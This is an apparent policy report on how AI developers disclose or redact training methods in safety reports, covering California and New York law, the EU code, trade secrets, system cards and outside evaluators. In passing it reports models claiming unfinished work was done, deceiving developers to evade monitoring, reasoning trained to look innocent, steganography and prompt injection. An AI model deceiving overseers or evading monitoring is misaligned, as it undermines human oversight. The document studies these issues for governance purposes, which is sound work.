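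There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's step labels, which helped other developers build better mathematics models, and harmlessness comparisons, which someone could use to train a harmful model. So a developer should judge a dataset by its subject and how someone could misuse it, and a technique by how many other subjects it would work on. A developer could easily disclose which harmful requests the training covered, but would need to take more care with a new method for keeping a model from exploiting its reward model, even if the description took only two sentences.

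A method's settings, such as the weight of a drift penalty or the size of a training batch, may be very useful to a team already using that method and nearly useless to anyone else. Christiano's argument about substitutes doesn't cover settings, because it concerns whether others would have found a working method, not how long they would have taken to tune it.

### Research papers and required reports

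Almost all of these arguments are about research that people chose to do. Researchers usually write a methods paper so that others can repeat the work, but a required safety report only has to let readers judge a model, which usually takes less detail. A required report should therefore speed up capability work less than a paper on the same method.

A report also tends to come later. A researcher may publish an idea before anyone has used it in a product, but a developer reports on a model it has already trained, and by then rivals may be close to the same idea. The size of the effect on one rival can be roughly estimated as:

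progress brought forward = speed-up from the method × time until the rival would have found it

If a method would make a rival's work 5% faster and the rival would have found it on its own six months later, disclosing it puts the rival about nine days ahead. If the rival would have found it in one month, the gain is a day and a half. Conjecture's worry about small accelerations still applies to a reporting system, because many companies would report on many models. Twenty disclosures that each gained a rival nine days would gain it six months if the effects simply added up, but some effects would overlap and rivals would ignore some disclosures.

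Researchers publish many methods that never work in a leading model, so a rival reading their papers has to guess which ones are worth trying. A developer's report reduces that guesswork by confirming that a method was good enough to use. If OpenAI had published one sentence about how it rewarded o1's reasoning, outsiders could have ruled out most of the hypotheses they were considering. That sentence would also have been safety information for anyone monitoring the model's reasoning.

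Conjecture wants the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming before anyone acts on it, because money and prestige already push researchers toward capability work. That standard makes sense for a researcher choosing a project but fits a required report less well, because a company's incentives usually favour saying too little, and withholding information also harms safety. A regulator would have reason to ask for good evidence for either disclosing or withholding information.

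### The missing evidence

There is very little evidence that safety disclosures have helped rivals build more capable models, and none of these writers identifies a disclosure that demonstrably did. Habryka's main example is a product, while Conjecture's and the 2026 critic's is a prompting technique that users discovered. The clearest cases of companies using others' alignment work, such as Amazon's use of Anthropic's prompts, involve research papers and public datasets.

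The absence of known cases doesn't mean that there are none, because a company has no reason to announce that it took an idea from a competitor's report. Even when a method appears at a second company soon after a disclosure, the disclosure may not be the source, since employees change jobs and talk to one another, and several laboratories may already have been working on the same idea.

OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally scored some models' reasoning is a useful example because it describes a leading company's training, and Redwood Research, an outside group, used it to review the risk. Discussions with OpenAI's staff also substantially informed that review. Competitors probably learned little about capability from reading that AI judges had scored the reasoning, since developers had been using such judges in training for years. This judgement is based only on what the disclosure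 contains, and nobody has checked what competitors did with it.

A regulator with access to several companies' research records could pick methods that one company had disclosed and find out when the others first tried them, whether they had been working on something similar, and how much their models improved. It could then do the same for methods that companies had kept secret. If the secret methods reached competitors about as quickly as the disclosed ones, companies would have a much weaker case for redacting the general idea of a method, though they might still have reason to protect the data and settings.

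## What reporting rules ask and what developers disclose

The main reporting rules for the largest AI developers come from California, New York and the European Union. The two states require public documents but ask for almost no information about training. The EU asks about training, including new ways of making models more capable, but in a confidential report. Developers therefore face the problem of separating safety information from instructions for improving capabilities only in the public documents, and they have mostly avoided it by writing very little about training.

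### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so post-training can bring a model under the law, but the law does not require developers to disclose what that post-training consisted of.

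Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, protect model weights and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

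SB 53 therefore mostly requires developers to summarize results. The only information it requires about targets is a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Alignment training might count as a mitigation, but developers only have to describe their approach to mitigations, which they can do without explaining how the training works.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. GPT-4o's flattery would almost certainly not have met this definition.

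California receives some information confidentially. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, when this materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that accidentally trained on its model's reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, would not have to report that unless it led to a critical safety incident.

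Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to show the full text to the state.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it went further than California's law. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it would have required developers to cover their testing procedures in their safety protocols and to give copies of the protocols, with redactions allowed, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that its broad obligations lacked "adequate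 specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53, including the redaction clause, but is stricter in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules. It may consider requiring developers to publish more or to send it their frameworks, so New York could start asking about training methods without passing another law.

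### The EU's confidential reports

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

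Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the rules. The report includes all relevant test results, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It also states the principles the company wants the model to follow, how the model should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).

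The company describes the model's training and data at a high level and explains how they differ from those of its other models. It also describes every safety mitigation and its limitations. The chapter's example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of it harder to identify. This resembles the concern about penalising a model's written reasoning.

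The AI Office also receives information that has little to do with safeguards. Companies should report developments that materially change the risks, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, or new architectures that make models much more capable or efficient. They also outline the techniques they plan to use on the model over the next six months. All of this would be useful to competitors, but it is also relevant to safety because regulators need to know how soon more dangerous models may arrive.

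The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may first remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
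| Results | Public summaries | Public summaries | Full results to the AI Office, summary to the public |
| Targets | Intended uses and restrictions | Intended uses and restrictions | Principles, priorities, refusals and system prompt |
| Training methods | Not requested | Not requested | High-level description to the AI Office |
| Safeguards | Public description of the approach | Public description "in detail" | Full list and limitations to the AI Office, summary to the public |
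| Government access to redacted text | None specified | None specified | Yes, except where national security law prevents it |

Even the EU's rules can let companies be vague about dual-use methods. On request, a company must give the AI Office a detailed description of its safety mitigations, but the chapter doesn't require an equally detailed account of training in general. A company would therefore have to describe its RLHF in detail if it classed it as a safety mitigation, but might have to give only a high-level description if it classed it as ordinary training.

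The chapter lists public mental health among the risks a company should consider. A company must also update its report if further post-training materially changes a model's behaviour in a way that undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. A report on the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic might therefore have mentioned the new reward for thumbs-up ratings. But "we adjusted our reward signals" is also a high-level description, and a reviewer who read it would not have known to test for flattery.

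### When a method counts as a trade secret

Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets, so what they must disclose depends heavily on how broadly that term is defined. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025) explains that American law protects almost any information that is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret. This means that the company protects the information, the public doesn't already know it, and the company would lose an advantage if a competitor learned it.

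Training methods meet these conditions easily. A company can keep its methods secret while selling access to the finished model, because customers see only the model's answers. A method that took months of experiments to develop is also worth more if competitors have to repeat those experiments. Hattingh's list of possible trade secrets includes training data, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify.

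By this standard, DeepSeek's failed attempts to reward reasoning steps and the limits Anthropic placed on its AI judge's probabilities in constitutional training could both have been trade secrets until the companies published them. InstructGPT's formulas no longer qualify because anyone can read them, but a company's current settings for those formulas might.

Neither condition depends on whether the information concerns safety, so the same fact can be both safety information and a trade secret. For example, the proportion of harmlessness data in a training run can help explain why a model refuses too little, and a company can also have good commercial reasons to hide it. In such a case, a redaction clause only determines which interest prevails, and the clauses in California and New York favor the developer's interest in secrecy.

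### A compliant report without the test

Hattingh reached a similar conclusion in September 2025 about four state bills, including the ones that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could work out the whole procedure from a one-sentence description of its premise. The developer could then redact the entire procedure and still comply with a law meant to inform the public about how it tests its models.

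Hattingh also expected companies to redact information that was only arguably secret. Usually nobody settles whether something is a trade secret until a dispute reaches court, and a company loses little by assuming it is. The bills had no process for the state to contest a redaction and no exception for information the public badly needs.

Both final laws still lack a public-interest exception and a procedure for reviewing redactions. New York's law has also become weaker in one respect. The earlier bill, as Hattingh noted, let state officials request the unredacted protocol, but the amended act has no such provision. The new office could require developers to send it their frameworks, but the act does not specify that these would be unredacted.

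A developer may not need to redact its testing procedure. The original RAISE Act expressly covered testing procedures, whereas both final laws require a developer to describe how it assesses its thresholds and to summarise its assessments. A company could summarise an assessment without explaining the test, and would have no redaction to justify. New York's "in detail" standard might prevent this in frameworks, but it does not apply to the summaries that accompany each model.

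The state has some means of checking redactions. A redaction must be "necessary", and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In California, employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations to the attorney general without retaliation. But an attorney general who has not seen the redacted text would struggle to know when to sue, so these checks probably depend on someone inside the company speaking up.

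Hattingh also worried that generous exemptions would make stricter laws harder to pass later. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under assurances of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the law changed. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a state law on publishing tobacco ingredients, although nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy.

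A developer could argue that SB 53 gives it a similar expectation about its training methods. The argument would be weaker in New York, where the law gives notice that the new office may require more publication. It would mainly affect laws that force publication, because information sent to a regulator that keeps it confidential would retain most of its commercial value.

### The case for protecting methods

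Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that the law has strong reasons to protect them. One reason is that a company required to publish every better safety method it found might spend less on finding the next one, because competitors would benefit without paying for the research. This matters most for methods with a negative alignment tax, which AE Studio hopes companies will adopt because they bring a commercial advantage.

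A company that redacts too much can also release the full text later, but it cannot take back details that competitors have already read. Some details would help attackers, and a method for training more capable models could help a developer with weaker safeguards, which was the concern Anthropic stated about Mythos 5.

Companies and officials have also objected to the rules for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as the burden of regulation. Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was too vague. In Europe, the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the AI Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

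The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to documents that competitors or attackers can read, and they do not justify making a company the only judge of its own redactions. Under the EU's arrangement, the AI Office gets the full report and the public gets a reduced one, which addresses most of these concerns. The safety chapter also points to a drawback of secrecy that the companies leave out of their arguments. It suggests that better and more efficient safety methods may merit "wider adoption", which is difficult if nobody else knows how they work.

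### A training section that hardly changes

OpenAI's system cards show how little companies publish about training when no rule requires more. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one paragraph on data and another on how the models learn to reason. Seven months later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated both almost word for word, mainly changing the model names and slightly shortening the list of filters for harmful data. OpenAI reused the explanation of reasoning for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

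The training did change during that time. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explains that it used to train the model on a single policy for when to ask users for confirmation before acting on a computer. It now trains the model to follow whatever confirmation policy its instructions contain, so that OpenAI can revise the policy quickly. The company also trained the model to undo its own changes after long tasks without disturbing the user's work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of the pretraining data and to grading during reinforcement learning. Both also affect capability, and a standard paragraph about reasoning does not describe what changed in either.

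The results sections are far more specific. In an April 2026 update to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's, with substantially worse results on two groups of tests. Its researchers read individual samples and concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the tests, though they could not fully rule out other explanations. OpenAI planned to drop both groups from future cards until it had fixed them. Readers can follow this diagnosis in detail, but the training section is too general for them to judge whether changes in how OpenAI trained the reasoning also affected monitorability.

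Anthropic publishes no more about its general training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only one substantive sentence on post-training, the one described earlier. The June 2026 card for the previous models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, lists the models' size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

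### Methods reported beside the results

Companies disclose more about training than the training sections contain, because they describe some methods next to the problems those methods address. The best example in the GPT-5 card concerns deception. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished work it had not done. To reduce this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model lacked, some tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to a missing image.

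OpenAI reported large improvements over o3. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The measures differ, so the changes are not strictly comparable. But a reader who knows about the training can see that the largest gains came on tests that closely resembled it, and may expect less improvement elsewhere.

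This disclosure comes close to separating safety information from instructions for improving capabilities. It gives the idea, the kinds of task and the results, but not the number of tasks, the weight of the reward or how OpenAI judged whether an admission was honest. A regulator could check the claim by writing new impossible tasks. The idea would also be useful to a competitor, because customers prefer a model that admits failure, but the competitor would still have to build the tasks and tune the reward.

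OpenAI also added a short note on method to the prompt-injection resistance scores in the GPT-5.4 card. Both tests came from the same data as the training examples, so the scores do not measure how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

The GPT-5 card's account of sycophancy is less complete. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But OpenAI doesn't say in this section whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores. If it did, the model might have learned to exploit that grader, as can happen with rubric rewards. OpenAI could clarify this in a sentence without revealing how its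 grader works.

### Why companies publish their targets

Companies publish much more about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has published rules of behaviour for its models. The GPT-5 card also explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's system-level instructions over those of a developer building on it, and the developer's over the user's.

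Neither state law requires this much detail about targets. Companies still have reasons to publish it. Customers need to know how a model will respond, and keeping the targets secret has little value when people can infer many of the rules by using the model. System prompts are an exception. Hattingh includes them among possible trade secrets, and the EU's safety chapter requires companies to give them to the AI Office.

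A long constitution can make a company's disclosure about training look more complete than it is. Readers of Anthropic's constitution learn a lot about what the company wants from Claude, but not which parts of the document training enforced most strongly or which were hard to teach.

### Omissions that need no redaction

Companies have given reasons for withholding some information. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it defends against prompt injection by training the model to ignore injected instructions and by limiting browsing to saved copies of web pages after the model has read sensitive data. It says it has other defences but does not describe them all because of "the adversarial nature of prompt injections". This security reason is plausible, since an attacker who knows a defence can look for ways around it. Anthropic has removed passages from its risk reports for commercial reasons as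 well as to prevent misuse.

Under SB 53, a developer must describe and justify any passage it removes from a required document. Such explanations are less common for training methods because the required documents don't have to cover those methods. A developer can leave them out without marking a gap or giving a reason. Readers may therefore learn more about a minor redaction than about the omission of nearly all information on post-training.

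Developers can give more specific information when they are legally required to answer a direct question. In its EU-required summary of Astra's training content, OpenAI states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model and reports the types and quantities of data it used. The company has not had to publicly answer a comparable question about its reward signals. The summary also applies to all later releases of Astra, so it will not show what further post-training changed.

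Outside readers have to judge the published results without much of this context. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, found several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment and limitations unjustified, including the claim that it could not use steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text). When OpenAI revised the card, it clarified how the training related to its honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave when doing so seems safe. It also added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

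Public reports so far show that companies can describe training for a particular behaviour, such as admitting failure, without publishing a full recipe. The reports give almost no evidence about whether companies can do the same for post-training as a whole, because they omit most of it. The AI Office is in a better position to find out, because it should receive an unredacted report on each signatory's new models. It could compare that report with the public summary to see whether the company removed only recipes or also facts that readers needed to judge the model's safety.

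## Dividing a disclosure by level of detail and by reader

System cards contain too little about training to show how a developer could divide a full account of it. OpenAI's 2023 paper on supervising the steps of a model's reasoning is a better example because OpenAI published nearly everything behind it, from the purpose of the research to the individual labels. Going through this material one level of detail at a time shows roughly what safety readers and rivals would each have missed if OpenAI had withheld some of it.

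### Sorting the step-supervision paper

The material that Lightman and colleagues published falls into five levels of detail:

| Level | What OpenAI published | What a safety reader learns | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | To reward sound reasoning as well as right answers | Which failure OpenAI was worried about | Almost nothing |
| Results | Scores for step labels and for final-answer labels | How often the reward model picks a wrong solution | Evidence that step labels are worth paying for |
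| Class of method | People label each step, and a reward model learns to predict the labels | What the training rewards, and in which model | Little, since DeepMind had published the idea in 2022 |
| Design choices | Which solutions to label, how to screen labellers, which settings to use | How carefully OpenAI looked for errors | Fewer labels for the same performance, and fewer false starts |
| Label data | About 800,000 labels | Material for checking the labels | The whole labelling job, already done |

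A rival's gain does not grow steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. DeepMind had found that step labels hardly changed how often a model's answers were right, so a company that cared only about capability had little reason to buy them. OpenAI then found that step labels beat final-answer labels on hard mathematics. From that one sentence, a rival could have learned where to spend its money, even if OpenAI had kept everything else secret. It may have been the most valuable sentence in the report to a competitor, although results are usually the least sensitive part of a safety report. Safety readers got less from the same scores, which didn't measure how sound the reasoning was.

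Naming the class of method helped rivals very little. But safety readers needed to know that OpenAI had trained only the reward model on the step labels, because from the phrase "process supervision" alone they might have assumed that the labels had also shaped the reasoning of the model that wrote the solutions.

Design choices are the level of detail at which safety value and capability value are most mixed. Over ten rounds, OpenAI kept retraining its reward model and had people label the wrong solutions that the latest version scored highest. That description gives safety readers evidence that OpenAI looked for its reward model's blind spots, but it also shows rivals how to cut labeling costs. If the 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency from OpenAI's smaller experiment held at full scale, a rival would need about 2.1 million random labels to match 800,000 well-chosen ones, and at five seconds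 a label the extra work would take roughly 1,800 hours. Withholding the finer details would protect little of this saving, because the description that safety readers need already contains most of the method, and any team with a reward model can rank solutions by its scores.

Other details are mainly useful to one kind of reader. OpenAI admitted only labellers who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and it gave them the final answer to each problem but no worked solution. These facts help a safety reader decide how far to trust the labels but are of little use to a rival. The training settings are mostly useful to rivals. Lightman and colleagues found that training was stable only if they adjusted the reward model in small steps. They also reported two approaches that worked poorly. In an early phase, labellers judged several alternatives for each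 solution step, which was slow and repetitive. In the smaller experiment, the model that selected solutions became unstable when the researchers repeatedly retrained it, for reasons they couldn't diagnose. A safety report could omit the training settings and both failed approaches without being weaker.

OpenAI released the labels because it considered the lack of such data a "significant barrier to entry" for alignment research. A reader who only wants to check the labels needs far fewer of them. If an auditor checks a random sample, the margin of error is about:

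margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of labels checked, p is the share the auditor finds wrong, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If 50 labels out of 500 are wrong, p is 0.1 and the margin is about 0.026, so the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The auditor would have seen less than a thousandth of the data, too little to train a good reward model. But a sample that small would have been useless to outside safety researchers who wanted to continue the work.

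OpenAI did withhold GPT-4 and MathMix, a dataset of about 1.5 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of mathematical text that had improved its models' mathematics before they were trained on any labels. Safety readers needed neither, but they did need to know whether MathMix included the test problems, which would have inflated the scores. Lightman and colleagues addressed this in a few sentences, explaining that they had removed the test problems they could detect but could not guarantee that none remained.

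### When one sentence is both

People who monitor models now ask whether the developer rewarded the model's written reasoning, and the answer is much harder to divide. Suppose a company publishes one sentence saying that no reward in training took the reasoning as input. Someone monitoring the model learns that training gave it no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. A rival learns that the company got its results without step rewards, and may stop spending money on them. The company can't shorten the sentence in a way that still informs the monitor but not the rival.

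A regulator could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether any reward penalised harmful or deceptive content in the reasoning, or whether any reward depended on the steps being correct. DeepSeek's report on R1 in effect answered the first question by disclosing that the safety reward had covered the reasoning. That answer matters a great deal to a monitor but is of little help in making a model more capable. The second question is more commercially sensitive, but a monitor has some interest in it too, so narrower questions reduce the overlap without removing it.

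The company could also give the full answer to an outside reviewer, who would publish only a conclusion. But if the reviewer writes that the model's reasoning is trustworthy because of how the company trained it, rivals can guess the rest of the answer. The evaluator METR had a similar problem. It explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

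The fact that the answer helps both rivals and monitors is a poor reason, by itself, to keep it secret. A rival gains less from it now that DeepSeek and OpenAI have published some of their experience, and a monitor can't get it by testing the finished model. A regulator could reasonably decide that it should be public.

### Five designs

Regulators and companies could use this kind of sorting in at least five ways, which they could also combine:

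| Design | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results and targets only | Readers can't tell why a score changed | Nobody has thought of the test that would reveal the problem |
| Also publish the class of method, without details | Rivals learn which directions are worth trying | The description is so general that it fits any model |
| Give full details to restricted readers | The public has to take their word | The company chooses, pays or censors the readers, or the secrets leak |
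| Put a public-interest limit on trade-secret redactions | Some companies lose valuable secrets | Companies decide that the limit doesn't apply to them |
| Have officials review redactions | The state needs skilled staff and secure systems | Officials approve redactions that are lawful but hide important facts |

Most system cards already publish little more than results and targets. That approach failed when OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and it would also fail for rewarded reasoning.

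Also disclosing the class of method helps if the description is specific enough to suggest a test, as OpenAI's account of rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure was. A regulator could ask whether the description would have changed if the company had trained the model differently. OpenAI's reused paragraph on how its models learn to reason would not pass this check.

### Readers who see the full text

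Anthropic has publicly argued for limiting some disclosures to selected readers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It had therefore begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its conclusions.

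METR also divides information by reader within its own staff, using six levels of confidentiality that range from public to restricted even inside the organisation (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

An evaluator with the private text can catch things that the public cannot. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would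 have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public has had to take much of this on trust. In the wider assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

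A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The redacted evidence concerned the speed of research, not an alignment method, but a company that withholds it from a parliamentary committee would probably be just as careful with a valuable training method.

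Some redactions have removed less. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, listed on LessWrong what METR had left out of its public report: the exact wording and further details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. A company gives up almost nothing by publishing such a list, and readers can use it to judge how serious the gaps are.

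The terms of access can weaken an evaluation even without redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. None of the companies could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left silently partway through, and each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had been slower to object to redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment.

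Each additional reader of a disclosure also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held the training methods of several leading companies would presumably attract more determined attackers.

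### The Accord and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to use outside reviewers when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published dates also do not specify what an auditor may read or publish.

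Companies and evaluators were already arguing about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days after him.

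The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule would reduce leaks, but it would also make comparisons between companies harder, and few people have the skills for this work.

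Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. The source was anonymous, but METR's account of Anthropic's redactions three weeks later fits this description well.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises both companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before decided on their own methods and findings and on what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators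 could say when it had made large cuts. Sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have moved on in its talks with some evaluators. Terms evidently vary, since Reuters also saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the companies' consent.

In METR's assessment in November, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence even though METR was an experienced partner. That is consistent with Anthropic's reply if an evaluator is free to state its conclusions but not to disclose the company's confidential information. For a dual-use method, that freedom may be worth less than it appears. An evaluator could write that a safeguard was weak but not explain why, and if the company disputed the conclusion, no one else could check it.

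Evaluators' funding is a further problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company for both income and access has two reasons to accept a doubtful redaction.

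### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh's first proposed change to the transparency laws is a limit on trade-secret redactions. A company could not withhold information as a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still withhold that information for another reason, such as public safety, and the law could list items, such as model weights, that always stay secret.

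Under this rule, OpenAI could have withheld its 800,000 step labels, because people don't need the full set to understand a risk. But a company that relied on reading its model's reasoning to show that catastrophic risk was low would probably have to disclose whether training had rewarded that reasoning, even if the answer helped a rival.

Under the limit, companies would lose some secrets they had paid to develop. The limit could also fail without anyone noticing, because the company would be the first to decide whether the public needed a particular fact. It applies only to what the law already requires in a document, so it would reveal little about training in California or New York unless those states also required more information. Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include and how to frame it.

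Under the second proposal, official review, a company would submit its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The company could then respond and suggest another way to inform the public before a corrected version came out. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking have similar procedures, and under the chemical rules members of the public can petition for a challenge.

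Such reviews would need officials who understood both machine learning and trade-secret law, and they would have to be quick to be useful, because companies release models so often. Private auditors may not be a good substitute. Hattingh considered bills in Illinois and Michigan that would have had auditors check compliance with the redaction rules, and doubted that firms chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade-secret claims. The same doubt applies to the auditors that companies are hiring under the Accord.

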